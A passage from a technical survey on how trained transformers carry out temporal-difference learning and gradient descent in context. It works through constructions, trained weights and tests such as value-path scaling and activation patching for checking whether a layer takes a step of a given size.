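Consider a process that alternates between two states, A and B. It earns a reward of 1 when it moves from A to B and 0 when it moves back. The context contains one transition of each kind, and each state has its own feature, so the weights are simply the two estimated values. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=1$, each layer adds half of each TD error to the value of the state where the transition started:

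| Layer | TD error from A | TD error from B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.4525 | 0.45 | 0.976 | 0.45 |

The discount has no effect until the second layer, because it multiplies the next state's estimated value, which is zero in the first layer. A one-layer TD model therefore always predicts $\frac\alpha n\sum_j R_{j+1}\,\phi_j^\top\phi_q$, which doesn't contain $\gamma$. One gradient step on a regression with the immediate rewards as targets gives the same prediction. So we can't tell from a one-layer model's predictions what its discount is, or whether it estimates long-run values or only the next reward.

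For other step sizes and discounts, the values after two layers are $\alpha-\alpha^2/4$ for A and $\alpha^2\gamma/4$ for B. These two values don't determine $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, because a model with $\alpha=3$ and $\gamma=0.1$ also ends at 0.75 and 0.225. To distinguish the two models, we have to read the value of A after the first layer, which is 0.5 in one model and 1.5 in the other.

The true values are 5.26 and 4.74, so three layers are far from enough. For this cycle, the matrix $A$ that takes the place of curvature in TD has eigenvalues 0.05 and 0.95. With $\alpha=1$, the contraction factors are 0.95 and 0.05. The error shrinks more slowly in the direction where both values rise together, and takes 90 layers to fall to 1% of its initial size. Doubling the step size changes the factors to 0.9 and $-0.9$. Above $\alpha=2.1$, the error grows in the direction where one value rises as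 the other falls.

Longer cycles have complex eigenvalues, which make the error rotate as it shrinks. For an eigenvalue $x+iy$, TD converges only if $\alpha<2x/(x^2+y^2)$. In a cycle of three states with the same discount, the limit on $\alpha$ is 3.2.

### Residual gradients, eligibility traces and average rewards

The other algorithms that Wang and colleagues constructed differ in where they use the discount. For the residual gradient method, the score path has a second pair of blocks, $C^\top$ and $-C^\top$, in the rows that read a context token's next-state features, so the discount affects even the first layer. On the two-state cycle, the first layer gives values of 0.5 and $-0.45$, while TD gives 0.5 and 0. We can therefore distinguish the two methods in a trained model by checking whether the second pair of blocks is zero.

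For TD($\lambda$), a different mask spreads each TD error over earlier states, with a weight that shrinks by a constant factor per step. This factor is $\gamma\lambda$ in the standard algorithm, but the mask in the construction uses $\lambda$ alone. To reproduce standard TD(0.5) with a discount of 0.9, we would have to set the mask's factor to 0.45. The discount would then affect both the prompt and the mask, and if we changed it only in the prompt, the result would no longer be standard TD(0.5).

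Average-reward TD has no discount. It subtracts the running average reward from each reward, which requires a second attention head and an extra memory slot in every token.

### Trained weights on Boyan's chain

Wang and colleagues trained their models on random ten-state versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for TD methods. The process moved one or two states ahead from each of the first eight states, with random probabilities. The ninth state led to the tenth, and the tenth led back to a random state. The rewards and the four features of each state were random numbers between $-1$ and 1. A linear estimate usually can't match the true values of all ten states with only four features.

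The tied three-layer model described earlier took contexts of 30 transitions with a discount of 0.9. It was trained on 4,000 tasks, with about 320 weight updates on each. Training also used TD, which adjusted the transformer's weights to improve its value estimates.

Models with two and four tied layers learned the same TD pattern as the three-layer model, with $C$ close to a multiple of the identity. One-layer models learned only the block $-C^\top$, as expected, since the other block can't affect a one-layer prediction.

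The published plots don't show the learned step size. Before plotting, the researchers divided $P$ and $Q$ each by its own largest absolute entry and reversed both signs where necessary. A model with $p=0.5$ and $a=0.4$ has a step size of 0.2, and one with $p=2$ and $a=1$ has a step size of 2, but both produce the same plot. The researchers rescaled the matrices because, as they point out, a model can learn TD with any learning rate.

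The division scales both blocks of $Q$ equally, so it preserves the ratio $b/a$. After rescaling, the sums of their diagonals approached $-4$ and 4, the values for negative and positive four-dimensional identity blocks. The effective discount was therefore close to the 0.9 in the prompt. The blocks that the residual gradient method needs stayed near zero.

One can recover the step size from the unscaled matrices as $-p$ times the average diagonal entry of the first block of $Q$. The code is public, and training one model takes about 20 minutes on a laptop processor.

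Wang and colleagues also compared the trained models' predictions with those of batch TD. To choose $\alpha$, they trained a transformer with the constructed weights and $\alpha$ as its only free parameter. It converged quickly, but they don't report the resulting value. The trained models' estimates approached those of batch TD. The cosine similarities between the two sets of implied weights, and between their sensitivities to the query, came close to 1. For a one-layer model, cosine similarity is the same for every positive step size because it compares only directions, so only the difference in the estimated values can show that the trained step has the right size.

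When each of three layers had its own weights, the first layer learned both blocks of the score path, but the block that adds the next state's value was weaker in deeper layers. The researchers suggest that the layers take on slightly different roles. A simpler explanation for the last layer is that its $b$ has no effect on the prediction, so training should barely move it from its small initial value. The middle layer's $b$ does affect the prediction, and a small value there means that the last layer uses TD errors that are missing part of the next state's value.

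The same pattern appeared, with some noise, on tasks based on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The tasks varied the masses, the pole length and gravity, and used contexts of 250 transitions. A recurrent network trained on Boyan's chain didn't learn this behaviour, and its error rose as the context grew. A linear recurrent network can't run TD because it only adds up tokens multiplied by fixed matrices, while TD has to multiply each TD error by the features of a state.

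### What the theorems leave open

In the family of weights in Wang and colleagues' one-layer training theorem, the only nonzero weights are a corner entry $\eta$ in the value path and the blocks $cI$ and $c'I$ in the first column of the score path. The proof that the average training update stays in this family requires that the features are independent of the process and that reordering them or flipping some of their signs doesn't change their distribution. Flipping all the signs leaves the predictions unchanged but reverses the updates to the vectors in the two paths, so these updates, which would take the weights out of the family, average to zero. Flipping and reordering individual features shows that the average update to each block is a multiple of the identity.

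The weights after one layer in this family are

$$w_1=-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_j R_{j+1}\,(c\,\phi_j+c'\gamma\,\phi_{j+1}).$$

With $c'=0$ this is a TD step of size $-\eta c$, and with $c'=-c$ it is a residual gradient step of the same size. The family therefore contains both algorithms with every step size. The theorem doesn't explain why training produced TD rather than residual gradient, or predict $\alpha$.

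*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) extended the theory to many layers. Its prompt lists every state once, gives each state its own feature, and replaces the sampled next state with the expected features of the next state. The layer sums over tokens instead of averaging and has a step size of 1, so each layer replaces the current values $v$ with $r+\gamma \mathcal{P}v$, where $r$ contains the rewards and $\mathcal{P}$ the transition probabilities. On the two-state cycle, the values are $(1,0)$, $(1,0.9)$ and $(1.81,0.9)$ after one, two and three layers. Each layer multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to the true values as depth increases. With $\gamma=0.9$, at most 4.2% of the initial error remains after 30 layers. If the layer averaged over the two tokens, it would need a step size of 2 to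 make the same update.

They also prove that the TD weights minimise a pretraining loss for looped transformers of unlimited depth. This loss, the size of the average training update, goes to zero as the number of layers $L$ grows, because the average TD error of the final prediction shrinks like $\gamma^L$ while the gradient grows no faster than $L^2$.

A zero loss doesn't show that training ends at these weights, because the average training update is also zero at saddle points, which training with random noise tends to leave. It also doesn't determine the step size. With this prompt, every step size between 0 and $2/(1+\gamma)$, which is 1.05 for $\gamma=0.9$, leads to the same values in the limit of infinite depth, so the argument for a zero loss should apply to all of them.

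The experiments used 30 tied layers, 20,000 tasks and 20 random starts. Training with TD produced almost the same matrices as training with Monte Carlo, which uses the observed sum of discounted rewards as its target. Both had the TD pattern, so the model doesn't run TD in context merely because the outer training uses TD. The plots again show rescaled matrices, so they don't reveal the step size.

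The researchers tested these models on sampled trajectories, and the error fell as the context grew. The error couldn't have fallen in long contexts if the layers had used the plain sum in the formula with a step size of 1. A state that appeared three times would get a step of 3, which would multiply its own error by $-2$ in every layer. The evaluation presumably divided the sum by the context length.

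### One TD step per generated token

*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) constructs a single linear attention layer that performs one TD step for every token it generates, much like the regression model of Huang and colleagues. Each generated token contains the current weights $w$ and a 1 in the reward slot.

The score and value paths have the opposite roles from those in the layered construction. For a context transition, the score path computes the whole TD error $\delta_j$, and the value path contributes the features $\alpha\phi_j$ instead of the rewards it carries in the layered model. The discount is still in the prompt.

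The step size depends on entries in both the value path and the score path. Suppose the value-path entry is $p$, and the score path multiplies the reward by $\rho$, the next state's value by $b$ and the current value by $a$. The update is then a TD step of size $pa$ with discount $\gamma b/a$ and rewards multiplied by $\rho/a$. For example, with $p=0.5$, $a=b=2$ and $\rho=1$, the step size is 1 and the model's estimates are half the true values. The theory fixes $\rho$ at 1, but all entries were trainable in the experiments, so we have to read $p$, $\rho$, $a$ and $b$.

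The generated tokens make this easier. On the two-state cycle, they contain the weights $(0.5,0)$ and $(0.75,0.225)$. If the rewards aren't rescaled, the first token gives the step size and the second gives the discount. The layer also has to keep dividing by the original number of transitions, because dividing by the length of the growing sequence would shrink the step size with every new token.

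Xie and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the error falls geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the limited context. Apart from logarithmic factors, the floor is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of transitions. Their proof covers step sizes up to $\mu/\lVert A\rVert^2$, where $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $A$. For the two-state cycle, this bound is 0.055, about 1/38 of the true limit of 2.1, so a trained model whose step size exceeds the bound may still converge. With a step size of 0.055, 16 generated tokens would remove only 4% of the error in the slow direction, compared with 56% for a step size of 1.

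They also show that the constructed weights minimise a pretraining loss as the number of generated tokens goes to infinity. The theorem holds for every step size up to an eighth of the earlier bound, so it doesn't determine which step size training will produce. It also assumes that all training trajectories come from a single process, whereas the experiments used 5,000 processes, with 16 generated tokens for each prompt. Models trained from ten random starts developed the expected blocks, but the researchers again divided each matrix by its largest entry before plotting it.

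### Softmax attention

Wang and colleagues had already trained a three-layer softmax model and compared it with linear TD. The model's value estimates were similar to those of linear TD, but its sensitivity to the query became less similar during training. The sensitivities were closer on tasks whose true values are linear in the features. The softmax model's output needn't be linear in the query, so linear TD described it only approximately.

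Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, derive an exact counterpart called weighted softmax TD. It stores a value for each state in the context instead of a weight vector and updates it by

$$v(s)\leftarrow v(s)+\alpha\sum_{k=1}^n K(S_{k-1},s)\,\delta_k,\qquad K(S_{k-1},s)=\frac{\exp\left(x(s)^\top x(S_{k-1})\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^n\exp\left(x(s)^\top x(S_{m-1})\right)},$$

where $\delta_k$ is the TD error of transition $k$ and $x(s)$ contains the features of state $s$. Each state thus receives an average of all TD errors, with larger weights for transitions that start in similar states.

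Each token in this version has two memory slots, one for the value of its own state and one for the discounted value of the next. The tokens don't contain the next state's features or the discount. The value path adds the reward and the discounted next value and subtracts the current value, with coefficients $(1,1,-1)$. A fixed shift then copies each token's value, multiplied by $\gamma$, into the next-value slot of the token before it. To get a step size other than 1, we multiply the whole value path by $\alpha$.

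Changing $\gamma$ therefore means changing the architecture, not the prompt or the trained weights. The weights can still rescale the discount. If the learned coefficients are $(\rho,b,-a)$, the step size is $a$, the effective discount is $\gamma b/a$, and the model multiplies the rewards by $\rho/a$, as in the version with generated tokens. Unlike in linear attention, the score path can't take over part of the step size.

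Unlike in linear attention, the query must be the last state of the trajectory, because the shift uses the query's value as the next value of the final transition. If we put a different state there to probe the model, we also change that transition's TD error.

In the experiments, Xie and colleagues applied one layer three times to contexts of ten transitions from Boyan's chain. They let the layer write only to the value slots and computed the scores only from the features. Over 3,000 tasks and five random starts, the three coefficients developed the expected signs and similar sizes, and the score path became nearly diagonal. The researchers' measure of agreement compares the coefficients only with each other, so it confirms the discount and the scale of the rewards but does not depend on the step size. Their measure for the score path also does not depend on the path's overall scale, which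 in softmax attention sets how sharply the model distinguishes between states.

### Visit frequency

The linear and softmax versions treat rarely visited states differently. In linear attention with a separate feature for each state, each layer changes the value estimate of a state that starts $n_s$ of the $n$ transitions by $\alpha n_s/n$ times its average TD error. The estimates for rare states therefore improve slowly. When $\alpha=1$, each layer removes only a thirtieth of the TD error for a state that starts one of 30 transitions.

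Softmax weights sum to one for every state. If the attention is sharp enough, a state attends only to its own transitions and receives $\alpha$ times their average TD error, regardless of how many there are. The table gives the total weight on a state's own transitions for $\alpha=1$ in a context where eight transitions start in A and two in B. The attention score equals the gain for matching states and zero otherwise.

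| Attention | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the context | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Softmax, score gain 1 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Softmax, score gain 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With a score gain of 1, the remaining 60% of B's attention goes to A's transitions, so B's value also changes with A's TD errors. With linear attention, B's update is small but uses only B's own TD errors. In the two-state cycle, sharp attention gives values of $(1,0)$ after one layer and $(1,0.9)$ after two, while linear attention with the same $\alpha$ gives $(0.5,0)$ and $(0.75,0.225)$. A fitted step size that rises with the number of visits is therefore normal for linear TD, but in softmax TD it indicates that the attention isn't sharp.

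Equal steps for all states also have a drawback. If a state appears only once, sharp softmax attention with $\alpha=1$ replaces its value with the estimate from that single transition, even if the next state was unlikely. The linear version gives such a transition little weight.

Convergence also depends on sharp attention. Xie and colleagues prove that if, in the long run, more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of each state's attention goes to its own transitions, the error shrinks with depth to a floor that falls as the context grows. For $\gamma=0.9$ the threshold is 95%, and B in the example above would need a score gain of more than 4.3 to meet it.

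The constructed score path uses the plain dot product of the features, which usually doesn't make attention sharp enough on Boyan's chain. A vector of four random features between $-1$ and 1 has an average squared length of $4/3$. With ten equally common states and scores of zero between different states, only 30% of a typical state's attention would go to itself. Training would have to multiply the scores by about 3.9 to raise this to 95%. The trained models' attention did become sharper during training, and the TD pattern in the value path appeared only after the attention was fairly concentrated.

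Xie and colleagues also prove that the constructed weights minimise the pretraining loss as the context length, and then the depth, goes to infinity. Their bound on the loss contains the term $L(2+\gamma)^{2L}/n$, multiplied by a constant. For three layers and $\gamma=0.9$, the term is about $1{,}780/n$, so it is small only for contexts of many thousands of transitions, while the experiments used contexts of ten.

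## Testing the attribution in a trained model

A step size of 0.5 calculated from a layer's weights is a claim about how the layer responds to prompts, and it may be false. The layer might not take a gradient step, or another part of the model might set the step's size. Dherin and colleagues can write the effect of any context as gradient descent, so we learn little from the fact that such a description exists. A specific step size is a stronger claim because it predicts outputs that the model may fail to produce.

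| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare predictions with a gradient step | Layers that answer differently on ordinary prompts | Other algorithms with the same answers |
| Compare sensitivities to the query | Layers that build a different linear model from the examples | The step's size, if only directions are compared |
| Compare weights after correcting for scale | Linear attention layers with a different update | Small errors in the step size |
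| Rescale inputs and targets | Solvers that adapt to curvature | What sets the step size |
| Apply the layer repeatedly | Layers that work only from a zero start | What sets the step size |
| Multiply the value path by a known factor | Solvers that become unstable at a different point | Which matrix in the path sets the size |
| Change a candidate activation | Quantities that only correlate with the step size | Copies of the same information elsewhere |

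Von Oswald and colleagues ran the first five tests on a single linear attention layer. The last two are proposals, though published studies include parts of them.

### The one-layer study

The control was a layer with the constructed weights. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned its step size with a line search over 10,000 tasks, then compared it with the trained layer on 10,000 validation tasks. They tuned the control to the regression targets, not to the trained layer, so the two layers could have disagreed.

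This comparison tests both whether the layer takes a gradient step and whether training found the best step size, so a layer that took a perfect gradient step of the wrong size would fail. We can separate the two claims by fitting the step size to the layer's own predictions, which also gives a more precise estimate. In the study's standard setting, with ten examples in ten dimensions, even the best single step leaves about half of the squared error, so a line search over 10,000 tasks is uncertain by roughly 1%. But if the layer takes an exact gradient step, its prediction on every prompt is $\eta$ times the prediction from a step of size 1. We can then calculate $\eta$ from one prompt and test it on all the others.

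The researchers measured the distance between the two predictions, the cosine similarity between the predictions' sensitivities to the query, and the distance between those sensitivities. Both layers are linear in the query, so each sensitivity equals the weight vector that the layer has built from the examples. After training, the cosine similarity was almost 1 and both distances were small.

If the trained layer's step were 10% too large, the cosine similarity would still be exactly 1, and the loss would be only 1% higher. The predictions would differ from the control's by about 0.13, compared with a typical prediction of 1.3. Only the two distances measure the size of the step, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how large the predictions are.

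To compare the weights, the researchers averaged the trained layer with the control. They first divided the score path by the mean of its diagonal, $\beta$, and multiplied the value path by $\beta$. Suppose the trained layer has a value gain of $-2$ and a score gain of $-0.25$, while the control has gains of 0.5 and 1. Each layer's step is the product of its gains, so both take steps of 0.5. Averaging the gains without rescaling gives $-0.75$ and 0.375, a step of about $-0.28$ in the wrong direction. Rescaling with $\beta=-0.25$ makes the trained layer's gains the same as the control's.

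The averaged layer had the same loss as the two originals for several input dimensions. This would be unlikely if the trained layer had reached its loss with a very different arrangement of weights. The test is less sensitive to the exact step size, because averaging halves any discrepancy. A step that was 10% too large would raise the averaged layer's loss by only 0.25%.

### Changing the scale and repeating the layer

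Changing the range of the inputs tests whether the step size is fixed. The table shows how much of the squared error each method should leave in this setting, assuming the step size of 1.52 derived earlier.

| Input range | Fixed step of 1.52 | Best single step for that range | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 78% | 50% | 0% |
| −1 to 1 (training) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 128% | 50% | 0% |
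| −2 to 2 | 504% | 50% | 0% |

The trained layer's loss followed that of the fixed-step control, including when von Oswald and colleagues drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, which were not used in training.

They also multiplied the task weights, and therefore the targets, by a constant. The layer matched gradient descent here too, but this test can't measure a step size. Doubling the targets doubles the prediction of a gradient step of any size, as well as the least-squares prediction. The test can detect a layer whose scores depend on the outputs, since that layer's prediction would not simply double.

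Applying the layer repeatedly tests parts of the weights that don't affect a single pass. For example, anything the layer writes into the input slots has no effect on its first prediction but changes the next pass. Both the trained layer and the gradient-descent control kept improving when the researchers multiplied each update by a damping factor of 0.75. The two also behaved similarly with other damping factors, though gradient descent was slightly more robust.

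### Where the agreement weakened

Agreement on unfamiliar inputs got worse in deep models with separate weights for each layer, and averaging the weights stopped working for most five-layer models. A twelve-layer model with feed-forward layers and four heads per layer still behaved much like GD++, but that comparison tests the whole model, not each layer's step size.

A single softmax head couldn't match the loss of one gradient step, and its predictions aligned poorly with the control's. A second head greatly improved both, but the match was still less precise than with linear attention. The trained weights suggest that the second head helped by cancelling most of the first head's off-diagonal terms. Each head's score matrix, scaled by its value gain, had sizeable off-diagonal entries, but their signs were opposite in the two heads, so the sum of the two matrices was nearly diagonal.

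Layer normalisation also reduced performance and agreement, but on inputs much larger than those in training, the normalised models outperformed gradient descent. This is evidence against a fixed step size in the prompt's original units, since a fixed step should overshoot on such inputs.

The number of training tasks also affected how well the layer matched gradient descent. A layer trained repeatedly on a fixed set of only 128 tasks didn't align with it, but one trained on more than 2,048 tasks aligned almost perfectly.

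### Two models with the same answers

A transformer can match an algorithm's outputs without running that algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues note that their measure of prediction differences captures agreement regardless of how a model computes its output.

In an example with two input dimensions, model A takes four gradient steps of size 1, and model B solves least squares exactly. The true weights are $(2,4)$ and the query is $(1,1)$, so the right answer is 6. A typical training prompt has the inputs $(1.5,0)$ and $(0,1.3)$, which give curvatures of 1.125 and 0.845. If we shrink the second input to $(0,0.3)$, its curvature falls to 0.045.

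| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A with value paths halved | B with value path halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-like | 5.997 | 6 | 5.48 | 3 |
| Ill-conditioned | 2.67 | 6 | 2.27 | 3 |

On the training-like prompt, the two models differ by less than 0.1%, so comparing them only on such prompts would not tell them apart. On the ill-conditioned prompt, model A barely moves in the shallow direction. Intervening on the models can distinguish them without an unusual prompt, as the last two columns show. Halving the value path in every layer of model A halves each step, but four half-sized steps still remove most of the error. Model B writes the finished solution in a single attention layer, so the same intervention halves its answer.

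Fu and colleagues used ill-conditioned prompts in this way to argue that their 12-layer model does not run gradient descent. Two studies from 2025 changed the prompt in other ways.

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* whether standard transformers are as precise as a numerical algorithm. They trained models of up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. At first, the error fell faster with depth than gradient descent's did, but it differed little between 32 and 64 layers. The best mean squared error was about $10^{-8}$, while gradient descent reached values almost a million times lower.

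They also multiplied the targets by ten. In exact arithmetic, this multiplies the squared error of gradient descent started from zero by 100, but the error of a trained 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of about $10^8$. So the transformer can't be running gradient descent accurately at every scale, though it could still approximate it within its training range.

One cause is that softmax attention multiplies numbers poorly, and every gradient step requires multiplication. Liu and colleagues prove that a single softmax layer can't exactly square its inputs, a limitation linear attention doesn't have. When they trained a three-layer linear attention model to output the result of one gradient step and then applied it repeatedly, its error fell to about $10^{-13}$. An attribution in a softmax model should therefore include the range and precision within which it holds.

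*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) tested a transformer on input directions that were absent from training. The inputs had 20 dimensions, but those used in training all lay in a random ten-dimensional subspace. The transformer did well on new prompts from this subspace and badly on prompts from the other ten dimensions, where least squares still works. This test is harder than the one Garg and colleagues used, because their model had seen inputs in all directions during training. Their model stayed close to least squares when they changed the variances, added noise or confined the examples to one orthant (a region where each coordinate keeps the same sign).

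Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent explains how their model generalises. Their result rules out a single step size that works in every direction, but not a learned preconditioner, because training inputs from ten dimensions provide no signal for adjusting a linear attention layer's step in the other ten. They also found that with more examples than dimensions, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude above that of least squares, even on prompts like those it was trained on. A model that takes only a few gradient steps would show the same kind of gap.

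In one study, activations in the final residual stream helped show when a prompt was outside the range the model could handle. Prompts from the training distribution shared two dominant directions there. A region fitted to contain 95% of these prompts included 94% of new prompts from the training subspace, but only 19% of new prompts from the unseen dimensions. If a step size fails to predict the output on a prompt outside this region, the claim that the model uses that step size may still hold within the range it can handle.

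### Scaling the value path

In a single layer that starts from zero, doubling the value path doubles the layer's prediction regardless of the attention scores. This is true whether the layer implements least squares or a gradient step, so telling them apart requires a test whose expected result depends on curvature.

One such prediction is the point at which repeated updates diverge. If we multiply the value path by $c$, the step size becomes $c\eta$, and the updates should diverge when

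$$c > \frac{2}{\eta\,\lambda_{\max}}.$$

Compare a gradient step of 0.3 with a ridge regression layer whose penalty is $5/3$. On the small prompt with examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, both predict 4.5 for $x=3$. They also diverge at the same factor, so even a repeated test on this one prompt can't distinguish them. The difference appears when we rescale the inputs and keep the function the same:

| Inputs | Curvature | Gradient step diverges above | Ridge layer diverges above |
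|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.625 | $c=10.7$ | $c=4.67$ |
| Original | 2.5 | $c=2.67$ | $c=2.67$ |
| Doubled | 10 | $c=0.67$ | $c=2.17$ |

The threshold of the gradient step is inversely proportional to the curvature. The ridge layer's never falls below 2, because ridge regression doesn't overshoot.

The damping experiment by von Oswald and colleagues is the closest published precedent, since multiplying a layer's update by 0.75 is the same as multiplying its value path by 0.75. They compared losses averaged over tasks, but a stricter version would predict each prompt's divergence threshold separately. With a step size of 1.52, the updates should diverge above $c=1.32$ for a prompt whose largest curvature is 1, and above $c=0.88$ for a prompt whose largest curvature is 1.5.

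In a deep model, we can scale the value path of one layer at a time by a factor $c$. The two-layer model with steps of 0.1 and 0.3 predicts 4.875 on the small prompt. Doubling the first layer's value path should give 5.25, and doubling the second layer's should give 8.25. If every layer takes a plain gradient step, the final error along an eigenvector changes linearly with $c$ and reaches zero at $c_0=1/(\eta\lambda)$, which is 4 for the first layer and 1.33 for the second. We can tell from these values which layer takes which step, which we can't tell from the unmodified output, and we don't need to read a prediction between layers.

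The full test for a linear attention model could run as follows:

1. Fit the step size on one set of prompts, with the loss, the units and the prompt length stated.
2. Choose new prompts with a wide range of curvatures, and write down the predicted output and divergence threshold for several values of $c$.
3. Multiply only the row of the value path that writes to the output slot. In a GD++ model, scaling the whole path would also change the curvature correction.
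4. Compare the measured outputs and thresholds with the predictions, prompt by prompt.
5. Make the same predictions for rival solvers that fit the original outputs equally well.

If $c_0\lambda$ changes with curvature, the layer doesn't take a plain gradient step with a fixed step size. If the error isn't a straight line in $c$, a later layer probably responds to the change in a way that gradient descent doesn't describe, for example by normalising it away.

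### Changing a candidate activation

When the step size depends on the prompt, the candidate for what sets it is an activation, as in the damped Newton construction. Suppose the coordinate $z$ along one direction in the residual stream rises and falls with the fitted step size. This coordinate might set the step size, or it might only correlate with it, for example if it is a noise estimate that the model uses for something else.

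The usual way to test the attribution is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a patch may change several correlated variables at once or create a state that never occurs naturally, and that several circuits may produce the same behaviour. It recommends combining patching with ablation (removing a component), held-out families of prompts and control patches of unrelated states.

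For a step size, we would copy only $z$ from a prompt where the fitted step size is twice as large, and leave the rest of the residual stream unchanged. The size of the correction should double and its direction should stay the same. To measure both, we can borrow a method from Fu and colleagues: keep the examples fixed, record the model's predictions for many queries, and fit a weight vector to them. For a first step from zero, we then write

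$$w_{\text{patched}} = \eta_{\text{patched}}\, g + e,$$

where $g=\frac1N\sum_i y_ix_i$ and $e$ is the part that points in other directions. The patch should change $\eta_{\text{patched}}$ by the predicted factor without making $e$ larger relative to the step.

A patch can also change the output simply by damaging the model. Three controls help to detect this:

- Move the residual stream by the same distance in random directions, and in directions that normally vary as much as $z$. These changes should not rescale the step.
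- Copy $z$ from a prompt with a different task but the same fitted step size. The output should hardly change.
- Use prompts on which the model's step is too small and others on which it is too large. The ideal step on the small prompt is 0.4. If the model takes a step of 0.1, doubling $z$ should improve its prediction from 1.5 to 3, where the right answer is 6. If it takes a step of 0.7, *halving* $z$ should improve the prediction from 10.5 to 5.25. General damage is unlikely to produce improvements in both directions.

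*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) includes a simple control of this kind. On 32 arithmetic word problems, it replaced a language model's activations with either activations from chain-of-thought runs or random values. The chain-of-thought activations produced improvements that the random values didn't. But random values can be very unlike normal activations, so a control that changes real activations by a matched amount would be more convincing.

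*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) causally tests an algorithmic claim about in-context learning. It uses prompts with several scored answers to one question and compares the model's response to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes rewarded outputs more likely. The study ablates the score tokens and manipulates attention heads that specialise in scores. Manipulating these heads changes the correlation between an answer's score and its probability, which is evidence that they pass on the reward. This doesn't yet locate a step size, because many mechanisms could change that correlation. The paper also predicts that updates scale as $\eta/N$, which a quantitative test of the heads could check.

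### What to report

Results should cover several training runs, including failed ones. Von Oswald and colleagues found that models with one attention head made almost no progress for a long time on some random seeds before the loss suddenly dropped, while models with two heads trained quickly and reliably. If training stops on such a plateau, the model may not contain a gradient step to measure.

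We should report the estimate's spread across seeds separately from its spread across prompts. The spread across seeds shows how consistently training produces a step size, and the spread across prompts shows how well a single step size describes a given model. To estimate the uncertainty for one model, we should resample whole prompts rather than individual queries, because all queries on a prompt share its examples. Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so it also helps to compare losses context by context, as Dragutinović and colleagues did.

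Tests should include prompt lengths not used in the fit. Before looking at the outputs, we should work out from the architecture whether the step size will grow with the number of examples or stay fixed.

Gradient descent and the rival solvers should have similar numbers of adjustable parameters, tuned on the same prompts and tested on new ones. For example, it isn't fair to compare gradient descent that has a separate step size for each layer with ridge regression that has only one fixed penalty. A model may also combine methods. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes examples in which a small trained transformer mainly used a closed-form solution based on layer normalisation, while some other mechanism improved the fit. For such a model, we should report what share of the output each method explains.

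We can accept an attribution for a stated range of prompts if three conditions hold. First, the step size, or a rule for computing it from the prompt, must predict held-out outputs at different curvatures better than equally flexible alternatives. Second, changing the proposed source must shift the outputs and divergence thresholds by the predicted amounts. Third, matched changes elsewhere must not have the same effect.

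We should reject the claim if the fitted step size varies with curvature in a way that the claim doesn't imply, or if random changes work as well as the targeted one. If the targeted change has no effect, the candidate may be irrelevant, or the model may also store the same information elsewhere. In the second case, we have to change both copies together before rejecting the claim.

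## Applying the method to language models and reinforcement-learning agents

In the regression studies, the researchers chose the task, the loss and the prompt format. A pretrained language model learns from ordinary text, so we don't know which loss its forward pass would reduce or where it would store its current estimate. Most studies of such models therefore test whether they behave like a learning algorithm, and few measure a step size.

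### In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that GPT models treat the examples in a prompt much as fine-tuning treats training data. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model's weights on a specific task.) They start from a single attention head without softmax. If $x'_i$ are the tokens of the examples and $q$ is the query vector, the head's output is

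$$\Big(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top\Big)\,q,$$

where $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ collects the contribution of the other tokens and gives the output without examples. A linear layer trained by gradient descent changes by a sum of the same form, $\sum_i e_ix_i^\top$, where $e_i$ is the gradient at the layer's output times the negative learning rate. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret the values $W_Vx'_i$ as gradients that the model computes in its forward pass.

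This comparison doesn't determine a learning rate, because $e_i$ already includes it. A value of 0.6 could be a gradient of $-6$ with a learning rate of 0.1, or a gradient of $-60$ with a learning rate of 0.01. The formula also holds for any weights, including random ones, and doesn't involve a loss.

Dai and colleagues tested the proposal on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using six text classification tasks. They gave each model up to 32 examples, either in the prompt or as training data. Fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and used each example once, in the order of the prompt. In-context learning corrected more than 85% of the errors that fine-tuning corrected. The two methods also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about zero for random changes.

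The 85% is weaker evidence that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning than it seems, because in-context learning corrects most errors anyway. On one sentiment task, the smaller model's accuracy was 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt, so in-context learning must have corrected at least 75% of the original errors.

In this study, Dai and colleagues used fine-tuning learning rates from 0.00016 to 0.2. They chose the rates that gave the best validation accuracy, not the best match with in-context learning, so the rates aren't estimates of an implicit learning rate.

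### Objections about weights and example order

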